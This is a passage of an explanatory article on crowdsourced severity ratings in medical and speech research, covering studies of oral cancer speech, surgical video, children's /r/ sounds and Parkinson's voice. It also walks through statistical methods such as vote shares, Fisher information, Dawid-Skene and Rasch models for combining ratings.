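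*Automatic evaluation of spontaneous oral cancer speech using ratings from naive listeners* (Halpern, Feng and colleagues, 2023) provides much stronger evidence that crowds can grade severity. The researchers collected 124 clips of 16 people with oral cancer from YouTube and divided them among five questionnaires, each with 100 listeners. After hearing one healthy example and one severely impaired one, the listeners rated how impaired each speaker's speech was on a five-point scale. Their mean ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of a speech-language pathologist.

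Extreme cases may have raised this correlation, since the pathologist placed half of the 32 recordings (some of which supplied several clips) at either end of the scale. But the crowd's mean ratings were also close to the pathologist's for the 16 recordings in between, differing by 0.27 points on average and by at most 0.72. The largest gap overall was for a recording that the pathologist rated 5, the healthiest score, and the crowd rated 3.59 on average.

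Individual listeners were also consistent with each other. The average correlation between two listeners was 0.83 to 0.87, so even a small crowd would have given reliable means. The listeners had to judge only how impaired the speech sounded overall, which needs little specialist knowledge. Halpern and colleagues expect untrained listeners to differ more from professionals on specific qualities such as breathiness. Their reference standard came from a single pathologist, and the 124 clips came from only 16 speakers, so the result may not hold for other patients.

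### Grading surgical skill

Crowds have had much less success at scoring surgeons from video. *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy* (Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues, 2023) compared crowd and expert scores for 64 clips of keyhole surgery to remove the oesophagus. More than 30 crowd workers and two experts scored each clip on a scale from 4 to 20. Both groups' scores averaged 14.34, but the crowd's mean scores for individual clips ranged only from 12.84 to 15.63, while the experts' ranged from 7.50 to 19.50. The ICC between the two sets of scores was 0.18, with a confidence interval that included zero.

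The identical averages are weak evidence of agreement, because a crowd that gave every clip 14.34 would also have matched the experts' average. Averaging 30 ratings narrows the range of scores by removing noise, but if the crowd could see the differences the experts saw, its scores would have followed theirs more closely.

Untrained raters can fail to distinguish novices from experienced surgeons even when the question is binary. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, Olsen, Konge and colleagues (2023) recruited 149 volunteers to watch 45 videos of surgeons performing parts of a prostate removal on a simulator. Besides scoring the surgeons' skill, the volunteers answered yes or no when asked whether they would trust the surgeon to operate on them. They said yes in 49% of ratings of novices, who had never performed robot-assisted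 surgery, and in 52% of ratings of surgeons experienced in the operation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The volunteers' skill scores were no more useful. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.29, and the scores separated novices from experienced surgeons in only one of the three parts of the operation. Two trained surgeons who scored the same videos did distinguish these groups, although their agreement was only 0.61. Reducing the number of categories doesn't help raters who can't see what makes one performance better than another.

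Earlier studies found that crowds could identify the best and worst surgeons. Olsen and colleagues point out that those studies used simple exercises, such as moving pegs, and that the skill gap between the beginners and experts they compared was unrealistically wide.

More recent results are mixed. Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, sent 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and hernia repairs by 48 surgeons to C-SATS, a company whose non-expert reviewers score surgical videos. On a 25-point scale, trainees and practising surgeons had almost identical average scores (20.21 and 20.25 for gallbladder removals, 20.45 and 20.46 for hernia repairs). But scores correlated with the number of operations a surgeon had performed, at 0.65 and 0.54 respectively. The correlation came mainly from practising surgeons and was not significant among trainees.

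The reviewers may have detected some real differences, but the scores were so close together that Laverty and colleagues doubted they could be used to set a standard of competence. C-SATS said agreement between its reviewers exceeded 0.9 but did not release the data, and agreement alone wouldn't show that the scores reflect skill. The number of past operations is also an imperfect measure of skill, so the study can't show exactly how accurate the scores were.

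### When experts disagree about the grade

A crowd's grades can look poor partly because the reference standard is unreliable. In *SmartPlus* (2025), four experts graded blood vessel abnormalities in premature babies' eyes, and the linear-weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.42 to 0.63. *Specialists' agreement and construct validation of a visual scale* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.30 among 83 examiners who graded how well patients' gums had healed after wisdom tooth removal. Specialists chose the most common grade 63.5% of the time and non-specialists 64.6%. That comparison can't show which group was more accurate, because the examiners' own answers determined which grade counted as correct.

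Reducing the number of categories can help experts as well. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) started with 31 features that dermatologists look for in magnified images of moles and similar marks. Twenty experts agreed poorly on many of these features, so the researchers merged the features into broader groups and kept six for the crowd to mark as present or absent. Across 248 images, the median kappa between a crowd rater and the experts' majority ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the feature. The categories had no order, so the study shows the benefit of simpler questions but doesn't test severity grading. About half of the 190 users who described their work were physicians or medical students.

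A fairer test compares the crowd with individual experts on the same cases, as Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) did with 198 ultrasound clips in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*. Users of a phone app graded B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs, as absent, separate or merged. The crowd matched the majority verdict of six experts on 87.9% of clips, while individual experts matched it on 85.0% on average. When the researchers excluded each expert's own vote from the majority verdict, the figures were 87.4% for the crowd and 80.8% for the experts.

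The crowd clearly scored above 70%, which a rater could have reached by answering "none" every time because most clips showed no B-lines. Both the crowd and the experts had the most trouble with the middle grade.

This crowd had far more help than Brady and colleagues' raters. Users saw the correct answer after many of their judgements and competed for cash prizes. The researchers counted an opinion only if the user had been right on at least 80% of recent clips with known answers, which left 114 of the 426 users. Just over half of these had medical experience. Duggan and colleagues therefore showed that a selected and coached crowd can match experts on three grades, but did not establish that untrained people can.

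### Measuring severity as an area

Researchers can sometimes measure severity without asking raters for a grade. In the 2016 retinal study, raters also drew rectangles around anything abnormal, and Mitry and colleagues counted a pixel as diseased if at least a quarter of the raters had marked it. Across the 60 diseased eyes, the area marked by the crowd correlated at 0.87 with the area marked by an expert. The crowd was less accurate about location, and the overlap between its markings and the expert's was about 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

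In *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* (2023), McNeil, Parks and colleagues used the same approach for a skin disease that can follow a stem cell transplant. Doctors judge its severity partly by how much skin it covers. The researchers recruited 291 raters to outline the affected skin, and counted a pixel as diseased if at least half the raters had included it. They tested the results on 711 images, which were different views of only 79 photographs from 22 patients.

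The typical error was 9 to 11 percentage points of the visible skin, depending on the group of raters. A group of 17 raters who often saw the correct outline did better than a group of at least 32 who saw it less often. The five most reliable raters in the larger group did about as well as the 17, so choosing good raters helped more than adding ordinary ones. Some images still had large errors, and disagreement among the raters did not indicate which ones.

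## Getting a graded score from many yes-or-no votes

A crowd can produce a graded score even if each rater only answers yes or no. Researchers use the proportion who answer yes (the vote share) as the score, since more raters will call an eye diseased when the disease is more obvious. This works only because raters disagree. If they all formed the same impression of each eye and had the same threshold, either 0% or 100% of them would vote yes, and extra raters would add no information.

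### How a vote share becomes a scale

Suppose, as before, that raters' impressions of an item are normally distributed around its true value, and that a rater answers yes when the impression is above a threshold. Then

vote share = Φ((true value − threshold) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the impressions and Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. An item exactly at the threshold gets half the votes, and an item one standard deviation above it gets 84%. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true value:

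true value = threshold + σ × Φ⁻¹(vote share)

If the threshold for "abnormal" is 1, σ is 0.8 and 73% of raters call an eye abnormal, the estimated severity is 1 + 0.8 × Φ⁻¹(0.73) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.61 = 1.49. This is in the middle of the mild range, although the raters judged only whether the eye was abnormal.

Researchers can't determine the threshold or σ from votes alone. Without some reference grades or measurements, they can rank the items and say how many standard deviations separate them, but they can't say which are mild and which are moderate.

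The formula still holds when raters have different thresholds, if those thresholds are also normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 0.6 for the thresholds, σ becomes √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0, and the same eye would get 69% of the votes instead of 73%. The curve is less steep but still rises with severity.

However, the curve flattens towards both ends. Moving an item from the threshold to one standard deviation above it adds 34 percentage points to its vote share. The next standard deviation adds 14 points and the one after that adds 2. A rise from 50% to 60% therefore represents 0.25 standard deviations, while a rise from 89% to 99% represents 1.1.

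Reversing the formula corrects this uneven spacing but can't restore the lost precision. With 25 raters, an item two standard deviations above the threshold has a 56% chance of a unanimous yes, and an item three standard deviations above has a 97% chance, so the two often get the same score. The formula also gives an infinite value for a unanimous vote. Adding half a vote to each side gives every item with 25 yes votes a finite score of 2.07 standard deviations, but those items still can't be ranked by severity.

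### How much information a vote loses

A mark on a continuous line can carry more information than a yes-or-no vote because it also shows how far the rater's impression was from the threshold between yes and no. Statisticians measure the difference with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine an unknown value. If a vote carries half as much information as a mark, researchers need twice as many votes as marks for the same precision.

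For an item d standard deviations from the threshold, the information in a vote as a proportion of the information in a mark is

φ(d)² / (Φ(d) × (1 − Φ(d)))

where φ(d) is the height of the normal curve at d. The top of the fraction depends on how quickly the vote share changes with the true value, and the bottom is the variance of a single vote. At the threshold this gives 0.399² / 0.25 = 0.64. The formula assumes that raters' impressions are equally noisy in both formats, that they err independently and that researchers know the threshold.

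| Distance above the threshold, in standard deviations | Vote share | Information in one vote compared with one mark | Votes needed to match 10 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 58% | 17 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 23 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 27% | 37 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 76 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 686 |

A yes-or-no vote gives as much information about an item below the threshold as about one equally far above it. It takes few votes to measure differences between borderline items, but very many to measure differences between obvious ones. For example, asking whether an eye is diseased will do little to separate moderate from severe disease if nearly everyone says yes to both.

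### When yes-or-no answers can do better

Binary votes can still give better scores if raters use the line inconsistently. One person may click only near the ends and another only near the middle, and the same person may mark the same recording in different places at different times. A yes-or-no question avoids this noise. For items at the threshold, votes are more informative than marks if the standard deviation of the noise in the marks is more than 1.25 times that of the impressions behind the votes. For items two standard deviations from the threshold, the ratio would have to exceed 2.8.

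The design of a slider can also introduce errors that more raters won't remove. In an online experiment with 2,000 people and 250,000 trials, Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016) found that decorations along a slider, such as tick marks, considerably biased where people placed their answers. A yes-or-no question has no slider, although its wording can still shift everyone's threshold for saying yes.

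### Rating children's /r/ sounds

Researchers have tested both formats on recordings of children who have trouble with the English "r" sound (/r/). This is one of the last sounds English-speaking children master, typically at about age 8. To judge whether treatment works, researchers need ratings from listeners who don't know which recordings came first.

The sound can also be measured physically, and this measurement can serve as a reference standard. The vocal tract amplifies certain frequencies, called formants, and the second and third formants are unusually close together in a correct /r/ (McAllister Byun and Campbell, 2016, *Differential Effects of Visual-Acoustic Biofeedback Intervention for Residual Speech Errors*). A smaller gap therefore indicates a better /r/. The measure is imperfect because children's vocal tracts differ in size, and according to *Protocol for Correcting Residual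 Errors with Spectral, ULtrasound, Traditional Speech therapy*, using the gap only partly corrects for this.

McAllister Byun, Halpin and Szeredi (2014), in *Online crowdsourcing for efficient rating of speech*, asked 35 trained listeners and 205 online listeners to rate the /r/ in 100 words as correct or incorrect. Groups of nine online listeners performed as well as groups of three trained listeners, the number researchers might typically use. By Condorcet's formula, nine independent raters who are each right 70% of the time are about as accurate by majority vote as three who are each right 80% of the time, so online listeners could be less accurate individually and still match trained listeners as a group.

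The university's announcement of the results, *Crowdsourcing a valid option for gathering speech ratings* (Medical Xpress, 2015), gives smaller samples of 25 experienced and 153 online listeners. It reports that the two groups' majority votes agreed on 93 of the 100 words. The online ratings took 23 hours to collect, while the experienced listeners' ratings took three months.

Nine listeners may be enough to judge a word correct or incorrect but too few to give it a graded score. The share who vote "correct" can take only ten values, from 0/9 to 9/9. For a word at the threshold, where a listener is equally likely to vote either way, that share has a standard error of 17 percentage points, or 0.42 standard deviations on the underlying scale. With 25 listeners, the standard error would be 0.25 standard deviations.

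The full crowd's ratings worked well as a graded score. McAllister Byun and Campbell report that these ratings correlated at 0.92 with the trained listeners' ratings and at −0.79 with the acoustic measure. The second correlation is negative because the gap between formants shrinks as the sound improves.

These correlations don't show that the crowd could tell two clearly correct sounds apart. Suppose words are spread evenly from three standard deviations below the threshold to three above it. With unlimited raters, the vote share would correlate at 0.97 with the true value, despite being almost flat at both ends. The correlation mostly reflects the large differences between good and bad words, so it stays high even though the vote share barely separates the best words from each other, or the worst.

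### Strict and lenient listeners

McAllister Byun and Campbell note that untrained listeners tend to be more lenient than experts when they rate children's /r/ sounds. Most of the crowd shares this lower threshold for calling a sound correct. If the crowd's threshold is half a standard deviation lower than the experts', a word that half the experts accept will get 69% of the crowd's votes, so it will pass a majority vote. Adding listeners won't change that, but researchers with some expert ratings can require 69% of votes instead of 50% before counting a word as correct.

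A strict threshold has a drawback too, because it can hide differences among sounds that fall short of it. Before treating 11 children, McAllister Byun and Campbell had two experienced listeners rate recordings of each child and count any distorted or intermediate /r/ as incorrect. Eight of the children got none of 63 words right. Those scores confirmed that the children needed help, but couldn't be used to tell which child was closest to a correct /r/ or to detect any improvement that fell short of one. More lenient listeners could produce more informative votes on such recordings, because their threshold is closer to the sounds the children were making.

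### Continuous ratings of the same sound

Crowds can also rate /r/ on a continuous line. In *Validating and optimizing a crowdsourced method for gradient measures of child speech*, McAllister Byun, Hitchcock and Harel (2015) had 100 online listeners rate 120 words from four children, recorded before, during and after treatment. The listeners' average click position correlated highly with the acoustic measure.

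Half of these listeners heard the words in random order and half heard them grouped by child. Ratings varied less when the words were grouped, perhaps because listeners got used to each voice. But less variable scores aren't necessarily more accurate. If listeners adjust their standards to each child, grouping could make it easier to track one child's progress and harder to compare different children.

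A large crowd's average can also conceal unreliable raters. Harel and colleagues warn that continuous ratings from smaller samples may be less valid than those from large ones. They therefore measured how well each rater's scores matched the acoustic standard and how consistently each rater scored repeated items, and used the results to develop guidelines for choosing raters.

*Deriving gradient measures of child speech from crowdsourced ratings* (McAllister Byun, Harel and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct comparison of the two formats. Each listener rated the same 40 words twice, once on a continuous line and once as correct or incorrect, so differences in hearing or equipment between two groups could not distort the comparison. The researchers had reason to test binary ratings because earlier evidence suggested that inexperienced listeners use continuous scales less consistently than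 experienced ones.

The researchers compared the average click position and the vote share with each other and with the acoustic measure, and looked at how individuals used each format. They give guidelines for choosing a format to suit the situation. The information calculation also suggests that the choice depends on the situation. If most words are borderline, votes lose little information, and slightly more noise in the line ratings would make votes the better choice. If many words are clearly right or clearly wrong and researchers want to rank them, the line has a large advantage that only very inconsistent raters would cancel out.

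Some researchers now store listeners' ratings as data in their own right. TalkBank's *PhonBank Clinical English PERCEPT-R Corpus*, a collection of speech recordings, contains ratings of how accurate each /r/ was instead of phonetic transcriptions of the child's speech. Some of the ratings come from untrained online listeners.

### Voice quality in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease often makes people's speech quiet or unclear, and professionals' ratings of these problems aren't especially consistent. *Preliminary psychometric review of neurologists' speech ratings on the Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale* (Dahl, 2025) found only fair reproducibility across clinicians and concluded that the ratings may not be good enough to identify patients who need speech services.

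Crowds have detected improvements in these patients' speech. In Nightingale, Swartz and colleagues (2020), *Using Crowdsourced Listeners' Ratings to Measure Speech Changes in Hypokinetic Dysarthria*, 36 online listeners heard randomly ordered pairs of words from people who had received intensive voice treatment. The researchers concluded that everyday listeners could hear changes that an earlier study had measured acoustically, although they only partly replicated that study's results. Choosing between two recordings works well for small changes because a nearly identical pair is close to the threshold, where each vote is most informative.

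In 2023, Tara McAllister and colleagues asked listeners a simpler question, whether a voice sounded typical or atypical. Wexler reports in *Crowdsourcing may help to assess voice training in Parkinson's* that they chose two categories to avoid confusing the listeners. The 250 recordings came from a randomised trial with 65 Parkinson's patients and 20 healthy people, and were made before treatment, after it and six months later. Listeners had to pass a screening task, and each recording got at least 25 votes.

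Listeners often gave the same answer when they heard a recording again, with a kappa of 0.65 to 0.70. The proportion who called a voice typical correlated moderately with an acoustic index of voice quality. That index combines several measurements into one number and, according to NYU Steinhardt, correlates highly with expert ratings. The proportion evidently measured voice quality more crudely than the index, or reflected features of the voice that the index leaves out.

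Even so, the crowd reproduced the trial's main result. Voices improved after a treatment that trains patients to speak loudly, and they were still better six months later. The crowd heard no improvement in patients who received articulation training or no treatment.

Detecting an average improvement in a group is easier than tracking one patient. If 25 independent listeners split evenly, the vote share has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 14 points. A patient whose share of "typical" votes rises from 40% to 60% may therefore not have improved. Averaging over a treatment group reduces this noise, so a moderately accurate score can be enough for a trial but too imprecise for decisions about individual patients.

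LSVT Global, the company behind the loudness treatment, contributed funding, and one of the researchers was its chief scientific officer and part owner. The random order of the recordings gives some protection against bias, because listeners had no indication of which were made after treatment.

### Scores built from transcribed words

Yes-or-no questions can be hard to answer. Loukina, Lopez and colleagues (2015) asked online listeners which words non-native English speakers had mispronounced, and compared their answers with experts' detailed phonetic transcriptions. Agreement about which words contained errors was low in both groups. The researchers suggest giving listeners the simpler task of writing down the words they hear in ordinary spelling. A computer can then mark each word right or wrong, so listeners don't have to decide what counts as an error.

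The two tasks measure different things, however. In a related paper, Loukina (2015) found that obvious mispronunciations explained only 16% of the variation in how well listeners could identify individual words. Listeners sometimes recognised an obviously mispronounced word or worked it out from context. In many other cases, they couldn't identify a word by ear but didn't consider it mispronounced once they saw it written down. Agreement was high when the researchers combined the results for all of a speaker's words, so the method was more reliable for scoring speakers than for finding particular errors.

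*Does the Use of Crowdsourced Listeners Yield Different Speech Intelligibility Results* measured how understandable 60 typically developing children were. Each child recorded 37 single words and 60 sentences of two to seven words. Five online listeners and two in the laboratory transcribed each child's recordings, and a listener's score for the child was based on the proportion of words they got right. Unlike a vote share, this graded score can come from a single listener, because it combines that listener's results on many words.

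The online task included eight recordings of an adult speaking clearly. The researchers compared the results with no check on these recordings, with a minimum score of 80% and with a minimum of 90%. The table gives the ICC for one listener and for the average of all the listeners who heard a child:

| Listeners per child | Single words: one listener | Single words: average | Sentences: one listener | Sentences: average |
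|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in the laboratory | 0.914 | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.988 |
| 5 online, no check | 0.681 | 0.914 | 0.813 | 0.956 |
| 5 online, at least 80% | 0.763 | 0.941 | 0.869 | 0.971 |
| 5 online, at least 90% | 0.817 | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.975 |

With the strictest check, the average of five online listeners was about as reliable as the average of two laboratory listeners for single words. For sentences, it would take 10 or 11 online listeners to match the two in the laboratory, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. When the first two laboratory listeners differed by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers recruited a third and kept the two closest scores. This slightly favours the laboratory in the comparison, but it happened for only four of the 60 children.

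The online listeners' scores were also lower, and adding more listeners would not have changed that. For sentences, the gap was largest for children just under 4 years old, at 7.5 percentage points, and fell to 1.8 points by age 8, when most children were easy to understand.

The laboratory listeners were students with little or no experience of speech disorders, so lack of expertise can't explain the gap. But they had passed a hearing test and listened in a quiet room at a fixed volume. The online listeners only reported that their hearing was normal, and the researchers asked them to use headphones but didn't check whether they did. Poorer listening conditions could lower most online listeners' scores, which would make this a shared error.

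A flattening curve helps explain why the gap shrinks for the clearest speakers. Suppose that online listening makes every word harder to understand by 0.2 standard deviations. A child who scores 72.5% in the laboratory would lose about 7 points online, close to the observed gap for sentences, while a child who scores 95% would lose only 2 or 3. But this constant added difficulty is only part of the explanation, because it would also produce a gap of about 8 points for a child who scores 50%, and the researchers found no clear gap for single words below 55%.

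The online scores still showed children becoming easier to understand with age, as the laboratory scores did. Similarly, in *Crowdsourcing for word recognition in noise*, even the best online listeners identified far fewer words than laboratory listeners, but the online experiment still revealed words that many people misheard in the same way.

The lower scores from online listeners matter when clinicians compare a child with norms based on laboratory listeners. For sentences, 54 of the 60 children had a lower percentile rank for their age with online listeners. Thirteen children fell from above the 10th percentile to below it on sentences, and nine did on single words. Only one child moved the other way. Because the gap depends on how understandable the child is, clinicians would need separate norms for online listeners or a correction that varies with the score, rather than one that adds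 the same number of points to every score.

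## Statistical models for combining ratings

Researchers can combine ratings with a simple rule, such as a majority vote, or with a statistical model that estimates each rater's accuracy or strictness. These models have often made far fewer errors than a majority vote on binary judgements, but on graded judgements they have improved only slightly on a plain mean, and some have done worse than a majority vote. Most errors that the whole crowd shares remain unless researchers include some items with known answers.

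### Majority, mode, median and mean

A majority vote on binary judgements gives every rater equal weight, as does taking the mode, median or mean of graded ratings. The mode treats the grades as unordered labels, the median uses their order but not the distances between them, and the mean treats the steps between adjacent grades as equal.

The mode, median and mean each minimize a different kind of error. Suppose 45% of raters call an eye normal, 15% mild and 40% moderate, and these shares are also the chances that each grade is right. The mode is normal, the grade most likely to be right, but it would be off by 0.95 of a grade on average. The median is mild, which would be off by 0.85 of a grade on average, although it has only a 15% chance of being right. The mean has the smallest average squared error.

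This helps to explain why the mode beat the mean in the 2014 retinal experiment, which counted exact matches, but did worse than the mean in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2013), which measured squared error. The 2013 paper's main data set contained ratings of how relevant web pages were to search queries, with about four crowd workers scoring each page from 1 to 5. The mean also correlated better than the mode with experts' ratings, probably because the most common of four answers is often tied with another or the most common only by chance.

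### Weighting raters by their error rates

None of these rules takes account of who gave each rating. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that does, and researchers still use it as a standard comparison for new methods. For binary judgements, each rater has two error rates: how often they call a diseased eye normal, and how often they call a healthy eye abnormal. If researchers know these rates and raters err independently, the votes combine by Bayes' rule:

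odds of disease = odds before any votes × the product, over all raters, of P(the rater's answer if the eye is diseased) / P(the same answer if the eye is healthy)

Suppose half of all eyes are diseased. One rater who is right 90% of the time says an eye is diseased, and two who are right 60% of the time say it is healthy. The probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the eye is diseased and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is healthy. The chance of disease is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although the majority voted healthy. If only one eye in ten is diseased, the same votes give a 31% chance.

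Under this rule, a rater who is right 90% of the time has more weight than five raters combined if each of the five is right 60% of the time, but less than six such raters. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

Using two error rates instead of one matters when a rater leans towards one answer. Suppose a cautious rater calls 95% of diseased eyes abnormal, but also 40% of healthy ones. An "abnormal" from this rater multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A "normal" divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12, so it is much stronger evidence.

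Researchers rarely know the error rates in advance. The Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates them together with the answers, as Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian explain in *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018):

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at every answer.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the current guesses to estimate that rater's error rates, and count how common each answer is.
3. Put those figures into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for every answer.
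4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

After the first round the guesses are probabilities, so step 2 counts them as fractions. Suppose three eyes currently have a 90%, 80% and 30% chance of disease, and a rater called only the first two abnormal. The expected number of diseased eyes is 2.0 and the rater caught 1.7 of them, so the estimated sensitivity is 85%. The expected number of healthy eyes is 1.0 and the rater cleared 0.7 of them, so the estimated specificity is 70%. Sinha and colleagues also propose a version that turns each probability into a definite answer after every round, which finished up to 7.8 times faster with similar accuracy.

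Researchers can count each rater's errors on items with known answers. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* describes the resulting rule for combining ratings as optimal, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm approximates that rule without known answers.

Votes alone are not enough to identify the right answers. Reversing every correct answer and changing each rater's accuracy from, say, 80% to 20% would leave the same votes just as likely, as Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright point out in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016). They rule out the reversed solution by assuming that no rater does worse than chance, citing evidence that the worst crowd workers answer at random instead of choosing wrong answers on purpose.

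The Dawid-Skene model can correct one kind of shared error. Suppose all raters overdiagnose disease, calling 95% of diseased eyes and 60% of healthy eyes abnormal. A majority vote of 25 raters would then get 85% of the healthy eyes wrong. But the eyes form two groups, one with about 95% of votes for "abnormal" and one with about 60%. The model can find these groups without any confirmed diagnoses and place the cutoff between them, at about 82% of the votes, which would misclassify about 1% of each group.

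This works only if the eyes form two distinct groups and raters are equally likely to err on every eye within a group. If disease ranges continuously from none to severe, the vote shares also vary continuously, with no gap to indicate where the cutoff belongs.

The model also assumes that every item has one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to ratings of whether conversations were safe, a question on which careful people can disagree. The model treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence and gave too much weight to "unsafe". The plain vote share is a better summary of how divided people are.

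More accurate answers don't always much improve a program trained on them. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) used simulated crowd votes to train programs that classify products by name. One type of program scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher when trained on Dawid-Skene answers instead of majority votes, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed items and false alarms. A simpler rule that weighted raters by their reliability made no clear difference with three or five votes per item, and added 0.6 points with seven. With three votes, weights change the result only when one rater outweighs the other two combined.

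### Allowing for difficult items

In the Dawid-Skene model, a rater is as likely to miss an obvious case of disease as a subtle one. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests, instead gives each rater an ability and each item a difficulty:

P(correct) = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))

A rater with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of rating an item correctly if its difficulty is 0, 50% if it is 1 and 27% if it is 2.

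Brady, Mudie and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Consensus Scoring of Crowdsourced Data Using the Rasch Model*, tested this approach on 1,200 retinal photographs from a public data set. Ten workers judged each eye healthy or unhealthy. The median worker classified 64.7% of the photographs correctly, and the majority vote 75.5%. A majority vote of ten independent raters, each 64.7% accurate, would have been right a little over 80% of the time, so the workers probably shared some errors.

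The researchers then collected more ratings through a new website and randomly split the photographs into two halves. For the first half, they compared the ratings with the expert grades and used the Rasch model to estimate each worker's ability. For the second half, they multiplied each vote by the worker's odds of being right about a photograph of standard difficulty and added up the results. A vote from a worker at the upper quartile of ability counted about 2.4 times as much as a vote from one at the lower quartile.

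The weighted votes classified 80.7% of the second half correctly, compared with 74.0% for the original majority vote. But the weighted result also used ratings from the new website, so the weights may not explain the whole improvement. In a fairer comparison, using the same ratings for both, weighted scores had an AUC of 0.908 and unweighted scores 0.889. The majority vote's AUC was only 0.739, partly because a yes-or-no verdict can't rank photographs within each category. Most of the improvement in AUC therefore came from using a score and more ratings, not from weighting the workers.

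Having a score also let the researchers move the cutoff. The most accurate cutoff raised accuracy from 80.7% to 85.0%, though the second figure is probably slightly too high because they appear to have chosen the cutoff using the same photographs on which they measured accuracy. Another cutoff correctly identified 90.3% of the diseased eyes but only 68.5% of the healthy ones.

### Why grades need a different model

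The Dawid-Skene model works with any number of categories, but the number of error rates grows quickly as categories are added. For each true grade, the model estimates the probability that a rater will choose each wrong grade. With K grades, each rater has K × (K − 1) error rates, which is 2 for two grades, 12 for four and 42 for seven.

Crowd workers often rate too few items for so many error rates to be estimated. The median worker in the first batch of the 2017 retinal study judged 28 photographs. If those had been spread evenly over four grades, each grade's three error rates would have been estimated from only seven photographs. A 20% error rate estimated from seven photographs has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

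Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, compared the Dawid-Skene model with majority voting and with a new method of their own. The table shows the percentage of items that each method got wrong:

| Task | Categories | Ratings per rater | Dawid-Skene error rates per rater | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
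| Telling two bird species apart | 2 | 108 | 2 | 24.1% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2 | 49 | 2 | 10.3% | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Which of two events came first | 2 | 61 | 2 | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Identifying spam web pages | 2 | 106 | 2 | 19.8% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| Relevance of search results | 5 | 88 | 20 | 26.9% | 16.9% | 11.1% |
| Age of a face | 7 | 61 | 42 | 34.9% | 39.6% | 31.1% |
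| Price of a household item | 7 | 80 | 42 | 67.5% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

The Dawid-Skene model beat the majority vote on all four binary tasks. Its largest gain was on the bird task, where all 39 raters judged every photograph. Individual raters were wrong 36% of the time. A majority of 39 equally accurate, independent raters would have been wrong about 4% of the time, but the actual majority was wrong on 24% of the photographs. Some raters may have known how to tell the species apart, in which case giving them more weight would explain much of the improvement.

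On the graded tasks, the Dawid-Skene model greatly reduced errors for search results, but it did worse than the majority vote on ages and only slightly better on prices. The model estimated 42 error rates for each age rater from 61 ratings, and 20 for each search rater from 88 ratings.

### Models with fewer error rates

Zhou and colleagues' minimax entropy method allows for both unreliable raters and confusing items. The chance that a rater gives an item a particular wrong grade depends on how often that rater makes the same mistake and how often other raters make it on that item. For any proposed set of true answers, the method finds the pattern of ratings with the most entropy (randomness) that still matches each rater's and each item's record of mistakes. It then selects the set of answers for which this maximum entropy is lowest.

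A second version, for ordered grades, assumes that raters mostly confuse neighbouring grades. It records only whether the rating and the true grade are on the same side of each cutoff. Rating a mild eye as moderate crosses one cutoff, while rating it as severe crosses two. Each cutoff needs two numbers per rater, so four grades need 6 numbers instead of 12, and seven grades need 12 instead of 42.

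This version had a squared error of 0.384 on the search results, compared with 0.930 for the majority vote and 0.539 for the Dawid-Skene model. On ages, however, its squared error was 0.794, worse than the majority vote's 0.730. The version that ignored the order of the categories did better, at 0.605, so using the order doesn't always help.

The method also estimates the probability that each of its answers is correct. For the search results, this probability was at least 90% for 1,178 of the 2,665 items, and 0.1% of those answers were wrong. It was below 50% for 173 items, and 42% of those answers were wrong. Researchers could accept the answers with high probabilities and send the other items to an expert.

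Lakshminarayanan and Teh simplify the problem further with a model that uses the noisy impressions and thresholds described earlier. It gives each rater a noise level and a probability of ignoring the item and answering at random, so erratic or careless raters receive less weight. The thresholds between grades are the same for everyone, so the model does not correct for strict or lenient raters.

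They tested the model on two sets of ratings of search results. The first used a five-point scale and the second a three-point scale. A lower squared error and a higher correlation with the expert ratings are better:

| Method | Squared error, first set | Correlation, first set | Squared error, second set | Correlation, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.866 | 0.604 | 0.854 | 0.318 |
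| Median | 0.775 | 0.638 | 0.746 | 0.336 |
| Mean | 0.699 | 0.664 | 0.649 | 0.359 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.706 | 0.663 | 0.698 | 0.423 |
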